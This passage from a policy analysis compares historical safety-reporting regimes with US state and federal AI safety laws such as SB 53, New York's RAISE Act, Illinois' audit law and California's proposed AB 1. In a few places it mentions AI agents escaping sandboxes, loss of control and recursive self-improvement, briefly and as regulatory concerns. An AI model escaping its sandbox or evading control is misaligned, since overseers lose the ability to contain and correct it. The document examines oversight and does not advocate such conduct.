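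The EPA also used the inventory for a voluntary programme, described in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992). The EPA asked companies to cut releases and transfers of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Industry reached the 50% goal a year early. But the EPA launched the programme in 1991 and measured progress from 1988, so it counted three years of cuts that companies had made before the programme began.

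### Data-breach notification

California's breach law, which took effect in July 2003 after hackers broke into a state payroll database, requires organizations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. Its supporters hoped that people would protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve security to avoid embarrassment.

The law spread further than any other reporting law described here. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and people in other states wanted to know why nobody had told them. By the end of 2009, 45 states had similar laws, and by 2018 all 50 did. Congress has adopted rules for particular fields, such as health care, but no general law, partly because members could not agree whether it should override stronger state laws.

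Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet. Romanosky and colleagues (2011) compared them using identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The estimate in an earlier draft was 5.7%.

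That effect is modest, and the data behind it are weak. Many victims never complain to the FTC. In one survey, 56% didn't know how the thief had got their details, which makes it hard to link thefts to breaches. But a breach law can't do much about thefts that begin with a stolen wallet or letter, and company breaches caused at most about 35% of the thefts with a known source.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used FTC complaints up to 2020 to study each provision of the laws separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states that had not, weighted so that the mix and the adopting state followed similar trends before adoption.

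| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Encrypted data covered if the key is stolen too | −11.5% |
| Right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

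The most important result here is that telling a regulator with staff and legal powers seems to do more good than telling only the public, although Kesari's method can't show why. The last row is surprising, since one would expect companies to abuse an exemption they apply themselves. People who get too many notices may stop reading them, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. The estimates are also less certain than their decimal places make them look, because they rest on about 20 years of complaints and Kesari had to leave out California's original law, which had too few years of data before it.

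Not all studies find a benefit. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. Breach counts are hard to interpret because notification laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement in security. Increased reporting is a less likely explanation for the result on misuse.

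Customers may also not punish companies that lose their data. In 2014 hackers stole about 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) used one large bank's debit card records over 20 weeks to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have dropped more at the stores near a Lowe's. The study found no such difference and concluded that breach laws may be ineffective.

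That conclusion is too strong for the data. The margin of error on sales is wide enough to include a relative fall of about 16%. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study design also could not detect a loss that was equal at both groups of stores. Still, this was the largest retail breach at the time, and the data would have shown a mass departure of customers.

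Together, the studies suggest that breach laws do a little good, more because people protect themselves than because companies fear losing sales.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection result as a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect on January 16, 1998, though cities could decide when to make display compulsory.

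*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection records with tax data for 13,544 restaurants and found that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. These results closely fit the theory in *Full Disclosure*, since diners could read the grade at the door and go elsewhere, and owners could see the effect on their revenue.

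But inspectors might have become more generous once a bad score could hurt a business. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. This became the best-known finding in the field. *Full Disclosure* used the Los Angeles evidence to present restaurant grades as its model case, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted grades after the study appeared.

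In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader set out to build on this result. They had been designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and wanted to know how large an effect to expect. The original study covered hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. They extended the data to 1983–2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which far outnumber hospital admissions.

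The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California, linked mainly to eggs from one large ranch. It peaked in 1994 and 1995 and was fading when the grades were introduced. Salmonella also declined in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading rules. In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if those counties had introduced grades, it produced an "effect" there too. The original model had also left out a term that let food-related illnesses follow their own trend in the comparison area. When they added that term, and either used southern California as the comparison or included a common infection the first study had omitted, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the grades from zero.

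Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article of the same title. They confirmed that the decline in illness in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, which is possible because restaurant chains cross county lines. But the grades would have had to affect Orange County more than Los Angeles itself, and illness was falling before they began, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

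Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the fall in illness, there is much less reason to think that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project still lists reductions in illness of 13% to 20% on its website, but it also reports evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

San Francisco offers better evidence that diners respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp, in which posting hygiene scores on restaurants' pages reduced interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9% and made them less likely to get a second alert. So people use information shown to them at the right moment, and some owners respond. It is still unknown whether fewer people fall ill. In both cities,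 the grades also depended on inspectors who could already visit kitchens and close dangerous ones.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, tried something closer to AI incident reporting. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving vehicles that drive themselves, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and cars with systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. NHTSA needed no new law because it already had the power to demand safety information. It could also order recalls.

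The first public figures, in June 2022, covered about ten months. They listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas, and 130 crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank companies. The figures did not account for miles driven, and Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. Buyers could therefore learn very little from the figures about which car was safest.

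NHTSA can follow up crash reports with investigations that gather more information. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving system, after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In May 2024 it had begun investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo vehicles, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo changed its software, and a year later it recalled about 1,200 vehicles for the problem.

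The companies knew that the agency reading these reports could force a recall, so they had a reason to fix the fault first, even if the reports didn't shame anyone.

The order also showed what can happen when a company leaves something out of a report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These sums are close to the maximum penalties in the state AI laws, and General Motors could easily afford them. California hurt Cruise far more by suspending its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash.

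In 2025 the Trump administration kept the order but loosened it. From June, companies had five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles that caused less than $1,000 of property damage, or crashes of driver-assistance cars whose only consequence was that a vehicle had to be towed. Some of this was sensible, since investigators learn little from a scraped bumper. In August NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many reports months late, so the agency was still prepared to enforce the remaining requirements.

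No study has isolated the order's effect on safety, and doing so would be hard because the technology changed so much in the same years. But investigators' use of the reports is well documented. There is not yet similar documentation for the reports that California receives under SB 53.

### Which conditions do the AI laws meet?

The published safety frameworks are hard to understand. Each AI developer chooses and names its own danger levels, so even specialists can't readily compare two frameworks the way a diner can compare restaurant hygiene grades. It took a specialist group, the Midas Project, to notice that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's safety reports.

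Acting on the information is even harder. Someone who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids getting sick there, but a company that switches to a more careful AI developer gains almost no protection from a catastrophe, because it could harm anyone, whichever developer they use. The public is therefore more like a factory's neighbours than its customers. Neighbours of polluting factories could turn to the press, the courts and their representatives in Congress, and could quote how many pounds of pollution a factory released, but AI frameworks contain no comparable figure. Investors, large business customers and sought-after researchers may have more influence on developers than ordinary users do, though there is little evidence so far that they choose between developers based on their frameworks.

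Developers do notice criticism. OpenAI answered both of the Midas Project's complaints, but it defended its conduct and didn't announce any change.

The disclosure rules are somewhat more likely to improve. Organized groups, such as Encode and the Midas Project, already speak for the public. Some developers may also prefer a law that makes their competitors publish as much as they do, which might help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI didn't fight the Illinois bill. New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, so it could require a common format.

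Confidential incident reports can't change company behaviour through public pressure. California's yearly summary will be anonymized, so readers won't be able to tell a developer with ten incidents from one with none. Confidential reporting can still prevent accidents if someone studies the reports and shares the lessons, as in aviation. Otherwise, its effect depends on the powers of the agency that receives the reports. The agency that receives carmakers' crash reports can demand more documents and order a recall, but California's emergency office, which receives AI developers' reports, can do neither.

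In Kesari's study, notifying a regulator with legal powers was one of the more effective duties. Illinois comes closer to this because developers there will send their incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can investigate and sue under the state's consumer protection laws. Developers will therefore have more reason to fix a problem before reporting it.

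## What separates the regimes that grew from those that did not, and how long did growth take?

The table below compares 15 regimes that began mainly with information powers. Lawmakers added binding powers over the whole industry in seven of them, 4 to 49 years later. Unions, parties or campaigners had pressed for stronger rules in most of those seven, but in few of the others.

### How the regimes compare

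Growth time is counted from the year when a law or order first gave officials a way to gather information from the industry. It ends in the year of the first lasting power or legal rule that applied to existing businesses across the industry, even if a different agency received the power. For Britain's railways, this took 49 years, from 1840 to 1889. "Organized supporters" means a union, party or sustained campaign that pressed for stronger rules. Where no binding power followed, the table shows how long the regime had gone without one by 2026, or by 1890 for boilers.

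| Regime | First information power | First general binding power | Years between | Trigger | Own inspectors or investigators | Enforcement power at the start | Organized supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases (US) | 1986 | 1990 | 4 | Emissions figures, clean-air campaigns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| Railway workers' safety (US) | 1887 | 1893 | 6 | Injury figures, pressure from the president | No | Over rates only | Yes | Grew; Congress wrote the rule |
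| Bureau of Corporations (US) | 1903 | 1914 | 11 | Court ruling, election | Yes | No | Yes | A successor got the power |
| Investment advisers (US) | 1940 | 1960 | 20 | No single event | No | Over fraud | No | Grew |
| Coal mines (US) | 1910 | 1952 | 42 | Explosion | From 1941 | No | Yes | Grew |
| Massachusetts railways | 1869 | 1911 | 42 | No single event | Yes | No | Unclear | Grew |
| Britain's railways | 1840 | 1889 | 49 | Train crash | Yes | No | Yes | Grew |
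| Boiler explosions (Britain) | 1882 | None | 8 without | – | Yes | No | Yes | Stayed weak |
| Dietary supplements (US) | 2006 | None | 20 without | – | Yes | Yes, if the FDA proved danger | No | Stayed weak |
| Greenhouse gases (US) | 2007 | None | 19 without | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly withdrawn |
| Private funds (US) | 2010 | None | 16 without | – | Yes | Over fraud | Unclear | More reporting only |
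| Office of Financial Research (US) | 2010 | None | 16 without | – | No | No | No | Stayed weak |
| Nanomaterials (US) | 2017 | None | 9 without | – | Yes | Over new chemicals | No | Stayed weak |
| Cyber incidents (US) | 2022 | None | 4 without | – | No | No | No | Reporting not yet in force |
| AI executive order (US) | 2023 | None | 1 without | – | No | No | No | Revoked |

The table leaves out restaurant grades and crash reports for automated cars because officials could already close kitchens and order recalls. It also leaves out emigrant ships, which had binding standards from the start, and data-breach notification laws, which mainly inform customers.

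The seven regimes that grew took a median of 20 years to do so, but that figure depends on some debatable choices. Until 1941, the Bureau of Mines needed the owner's permission to enter a mine. If its early research does not count as an information power, coal mining took 11 years instead of 42, and the median falls to 11. For American railways, Congress wrote the 1893 safety rule itself, and the Interstate Commerce Commission could not order safety equipment until 1920. Counting to 1920 makes the commission's time 33 years and would raise the median from 20 to 33.

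Some powers were too brief or too narrow to count. Federal inspectors could close dangerous mines while the government controlled the industry, but they lost that authority on June 30, 1947 (Westfield, 1961, *IC 8042 Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-60*). Limits on hydrofluorocarbons covered only one family of greenhouse gases. The hardest choice was whether to count the FDA's 2011 power to order recalls. The table leaves it out because it did not grow out of supplement reports. Counting it would add an eighth success, one that took five years.

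Officials also gained power over new businesses much sooner than over existing ones. After two years, Britain let its inspectors postpone the opening of new railway lines. In Massachusetts, new railroad companies needed the board's approval to form from 1873, four years after the board began work, according to SNAC. These rules were probably easier for companies to accept because they left existing lines alone.

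### Learning was often faster than persuading

In several cases, regulators already knew what was wrong during these years, so better reporting may not have shortened the wait. The Bureau of Corporations suggested federal licences in 1904, a year after it opened, but Congress took another ten years to create a regulator with binding powers. The Bureau of Mines "soon discovered" the fundamental causes of mine explosions and how to prevent them, according to Forbes, and told the industry, but disasters continued for decades.

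The investment adviser case shows the delay most clearly. In January 1945 the SEC told Congress that the 1940 Act "cannot be effectively enforced in its present form". Of the 718 registered advisers, 128 said they held clients' money or securities or were willing to, but the SEC could not inspect their books to check that nothing was missing. At least 131 more advisers claimed that they did not have to register. The original bill had included a power to inspect, but Congress removed it after advisers objected that inspections might expose clients' confidences. The SEC spent about five years documenting the resulting gap, and Congress took another 15 years to close it.

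British officials took longer to ask for compulsion, partly because some of them, like Captain Galton, opposed it. Even after a royal commission recommended stronger powers in 1877, Parliament took 12 years to grant them. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) describes how railway companies held off regulation in that period. They had many representatives in Parliament, promised to make improvements voluntarily, and refused to recognize trade unions. Court decisions also made it hard for injured workers to win compensation, so companies had less financial reason to prevent accidents.

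Those defences weakened in the 1890s, when the companies lost seats in Parliament and the unions grew. In 1900, 60 years after the first reporting law, Parliament let the Board of Trade write general rules for railway workers' safety. Poor information had contributed to that delay. Esbester writes that some companies had ignored the 1840 duty to report accidents, and that others had apparently assumed it covered only passengers. Parliament did not try to make companies include workers in their reports until 1871, 31 years after the duty began.

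California found a gap in its reporting trigger less than seven months after SB 53 took effect. That is encouragingly fast, but in most of the older cases, what came after finding a gap took longer than finding it.

### Which factors recur?

The clearest difference is that the regimes that grew were more likely to have organized supporters. Five of the seven that grew had them, compared with two of the eight that did not grow. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because people who write the history of a successful law look for the campaigners behind it. The regulation of investment advisers also shows that an agency can gain powers without much of a campaign, at least when lawmakers have already given it similar powers over a neighbouring industry.

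Inspectors or investigators were about as common in both groups (five of seven and five of eight), which is weak support for MacDonagh's theory that inspectors drive growth. The history of a single industry, coal mining, fits his theory better. Coal mining regulation went 31 years without a right of entry, but gained some enforcement powers 11 years after getting one. Seeing a problem at first hand may help an agency argue for more powers, but it has often not been enough to get them.

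Regimes whose agencies already had some enforcement power were not more likely to grow either. Three of the seven successes had such power, as did four of the eight others. But the three successes with it took an average of 10 years ((4 + 6 + 20) ÷ 3), while the four successes without it took an average of 36 ((11 + 42 + 42 + 49) ÷ 4). Lawmakers may find it easier to extend an agency's authority than to grant the government any for the first time. With so few cases, though, one different date could change the averages a lot. New York's office can at least fine companies that fail to register, while Cal OES starts with no enforcement power.

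Disasters immediately preceded only two of the seven successes, Britain's railways and American coal mines. In both industries, earlier proposals had failed before a disaster helped one pass. But disasters can also lead to another reporting law. The Batley explosion led to boiler inquiries, Bhopal to the Toxics Release Inventory, and the Colonial Pipeline attack to CIRCIA. The result of a disaster therefore depends heavily on which proposal has enough support to pass.

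The parties disagreed sharply over both of the regimes that a new administration revoked or began to dismantle, those for AI and greenhouse gases. The older regimes lasted through many changes of government. Supporters of a reporting law may therefore need to win over some opponents for it to survive long enough to grow.

### Why seven out of 15 is not a success rate

These 15 regimes are not a random sample of reporting laws. A reporting duty that an agency quietly stopped enforcing may have left hardly any trace. Massachusetts created two earlier railroad boards, in 1845 and 1864, and, according to SNAC, abolished each about a year later. They had narrower jobs than the 1869 board, so they aren't clear failures of the same strategy, but a history that began with Charles Francis Adams would miss them.

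The modern regimes also haven't had as long to grow. Britain's railway law would have looked like a failure after 20 years, or even 40. Statisticians handle this by counting each regime only for the years in which they can observe it. At each date when a regime grew, they work out what share of those still under observation did not, then multiply the shares together. For the table, the share still without general binding powers after 20 years would be:

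13/14 × 11/12 × 8/9 × 4/5 ≈ 61%

On this calculation, half the regimes would have grown by year 42, compared with a median of 20 years among only the regimes that grew. Both figures come from a hand-picked set, so neither is a forecast. The comparison shows only that leaving out the regimes that did not grow makes growth seem faster.

It's also hard to separate the effect of reports from that of disasters. It's unclear whether Parliament would have passed a similar law after Armagh without 49 years of reports. An inquiry into the crash could have identified the faulty brake without the reports, but showing how many other trains had the same problem would have been much harder.

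The order of events alone does not show what would have happened without the first law in any of the 15 cases.

A better study would draw a random sample of several hundred laws from all those that created a new safety reporting duty in, say, the American states and Britain between 1900 and 1990. The sample would include obscure and repealed laws, and researchers would follow each for at least 30 years. One team would record the regulator's initial powers, staff, supporters and industry opposition without knowing what happened later, so that later success could not bias the record. Another team would record when the regulator gained binding powers or lost its power to require reports.

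The researchers would also need a comparison group. They could match each state that passed a reporting law with one where a similar bill narrowly failed, then count the binding rules in each. If the states with reporting laws gained binding powers sooner, especially in years without a disaster, that would be good evidence that reporting helps. If the other states caught up or moved ahead, a weak first law might be delaying stronger ones. The matched states would still differ, but comparing them would be much fairer than comparing laws on coal mines with laws on vitamin pills.

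### Can the law keep up with AI?

Even a strategy that usually works may take too long if the industry changes faster than the law. Anthropic is an extreme example. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, about a 12-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.3 months. Growth then slowed to 47% in the most recent quarter, but at that rate revenue would still double in less than six months.

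Other companies have grown more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year. He found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue growth gives a rough idea of how quickly customers are coming to depend on the technology, and of how much more money companies will have for opposing a law if lawmakers wait. Revenue doesn't measure danger, though, and no company can grow this fast for long.

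The pace of research is more directly relevant to safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of it. The researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

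Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Even so, the older regimes' timelines are concerning for AI oversight. The fastest regime in the table took four years to produce binding powers. If METR's range held, four years would bring as much progress as 4.4 to 11.6 years at Anthropic's earlier pace. Four years from the signing of SB 53 is September 2029, and 20 years is September 2045.

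Some observers expect the decisive changes much sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Extrapolation doesn't explain why a trend will continue, and a shortage of computing power or good ideas could still slow this one. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If governments need stronger powers before AI can automate AI research, as *The Closing Window* argues, even the fastest past growth in such powers could be too slow.

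One reply is that AI law is moving faster too. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement on July 6, 2026, 280 days after Newsom signed SB 53. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. By comparison, the SEC waited 20 years to inspect advisers' books, and the Bureau of Mines waited 31 years for a right to enter mines.

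This reply is convincing for information powers but not yet for binding ones. The audits only check compliance, and they don't start until January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. Illinois also wasn't acting on lessons from California's reports, because Pritzker signed the law ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

A stronger reply is that lawmakers can act quickly once they agree. Parliament passed a law less than seven months after the Armagh accident, as did Congress after West Frankfort. California also already has a detailed proposal for binding powers, SB 1047, that it could return to. But an AI incident as deadly as those accidents would exceed the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe, so a law passed in response would come after the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

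Britain's power over new railway lines, which took two years to gain, may be the most hopeful precedent. Railway lines stayed in use for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models far more often, so a power to delay new models could soon cover most of the systems in use. Frequent replacement would also make the power harder to win, because it would affect established companies' next products as well as those of newcomers.

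## Does a weak first law help or hinder a stronger one in AI?

By early December 2026, just over 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, neither Congress nor any state had passed an AI safety law that let officials block a dangerous frontier model, though lawmakers in California and Washington had proposed several. It is hard to say how much SB 53 contributed to these proposals, because 2026 also brought a model with alarming hacking skills, the Hugging Face break-in and a change of control in Congress.

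### What each side expects

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, a modest law gives other legislatures wording to build on and gets companies used to complying. *Trust but Verify*, written by people who designed California's approach, argues that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still needs better evaluation of models, fuller information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

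The opposing argument is that a weak law takes the place of a strong one. It can satisfy the public's demand for action, and its narrow definitions can become hard to change as other states copy them. Industry can also offer to accept a weak federal law in return for preemption, which means that the federal law overrides state laws. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 was already a compromise because technology companies had lobbied to weaken it.

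If the supporters are right, we would expect later laws to go beyond SB 53. If the critics are right, we would expect later laws to stop at about the same level, or Congress to pass a similar law that blocks states from going further.

### SB 53 was both a floor and a ceiling

California's SB 53 helped weaken a stricter bill in New York. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. Hochul's amendments then brought the New York bill close to SB 53's text. Scott Wiener's office, by contrast, describes the RAISE Act as having "built on SB 53".

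This is the best evidence for the critics, but it doesn't prove that New York would have had a stronger law without SB 53. Hochul might have vetoed the original bill if California had not provided a model she could accept. New York also kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained an office that can write rules.

Illinois fits the supporters' argument better. It took most of California's text and added the kind of outside audit that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, backed the New York and Illinois laws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

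Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same pattern, and Michigan's includes audits. Neither had passed when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones similar to companies' existing practices had become law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The spread of SB 53 may therefore reflect how much regulation the industry will tolerate more than what states have learned from California. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, California had published nothing about what its own reports contained.

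New York and Illinois also copied the mistakes in California's SB 53. In all three states, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt. New York's office may be able to fill this gap by regulation, but California and Illinois would each need to pass a new law.

### What happened when OpenAI asked for a stronger law?

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, not just after release. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

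OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of the incidents, limited to conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover an agent that escaped its sandbox but stayed inside the developer's own network, or one that took a website offline without accessing confidential information.

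OpenAI may have had several motives for asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, who argued that costly monitoring rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had itself told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply. The concern about smaller competitors is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, since few start-ups come close to $500 million in revenue.

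OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He still welcomed the request, because policymakers often don't realize that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California appears not to have amended SB 53 in 2026. Wiener's spokesperson did not respond to Politico's questions about OpenAI's proposal, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, lead authors of the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outside verification. They wrote that AI's advances were likely to outpace "the current speed of government action", according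 to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but their appeal suggests that even these legislators doubted stronger laws would come in time.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned Cal OES about SB 53 in August, introduced a much stronger bill, AB 1, on December 7. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

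| | SB 53 | AB 1, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone is hurt | Covers incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
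| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information |

AB 1 would give Cal OES its first binding power over frontier developers. If the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it in autumn 2027, it would follow SB 53 by about two years, half the gap in the toxic-release regime, which was the fastest of the older ones. But SB 1047 also passed the legislature and was then vetoed.

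AB 1 supports part of the theory that reporting laws grow stronger over time. Legislators can point to a specific failure in SB 53 and amend that law instead of designing a new system. But they didn't learn of the failure from the reports SB 53 requires. Bauer-Kahan's office writes that much of what is known about the recent incidents came from companies' voluntary disclosures. Some of AB 1's campaigners were also active before SB 53 passed. Encode, a sponsor of AB 1, campaigned for SB 53 too, and the earlier law may have given it a better argument.

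### The federal proposals

Congress has moved from trying to stop state AI laws towards offering something in exchange for them. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | Proposal or order | Main powers or duties | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Lawsuits and funding limits aimed at states | Challenges them | Signed |
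| June 2026 | Executive order on testing | Voluntary federal access to models before release | None | Signed |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Overrides laws on frontier safety reporting and audits | Introduced in the House |
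| September 2026 | Senate draft | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Not enacted |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act | Near-miss reports and corrective orders | Keeps stronger state laws | Proposed |

The campaign for preemption began before SB 53. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That November, Republicans were again looking for a way to block enforcement of those laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

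Trump's executive order followed on December 11. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Representative Don Beyer and other Democrats responded with a bill to nullify the order, according to AI Law Wiki's *GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026). Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

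In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal framework that would override existing and future state laws. The next month, Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, then said the administration was considering an order allowing the release of such models only after they had "been proven safe".

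The order Trump signed in June was much weaker, because companies could choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, also reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A voluntary arrangement can work while companies want the government's goodwill, but officials may receive little information if companies lose interest, as happened with the older British and American schemes for nanomaterials.

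CSIS reports that the federal government did use a binding power on June 12, when it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This power came from older export laws and did not depend on AI reporting, so officials can sometimes act quickly without a reporting-first law. However, restricting users by citizenship does not make the models themselves safer.

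#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It borrowed heavily from SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and the draft defined catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), it went beyond SB 53 by requiring outside audits. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

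In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. According to the *AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a state law from preempting it.

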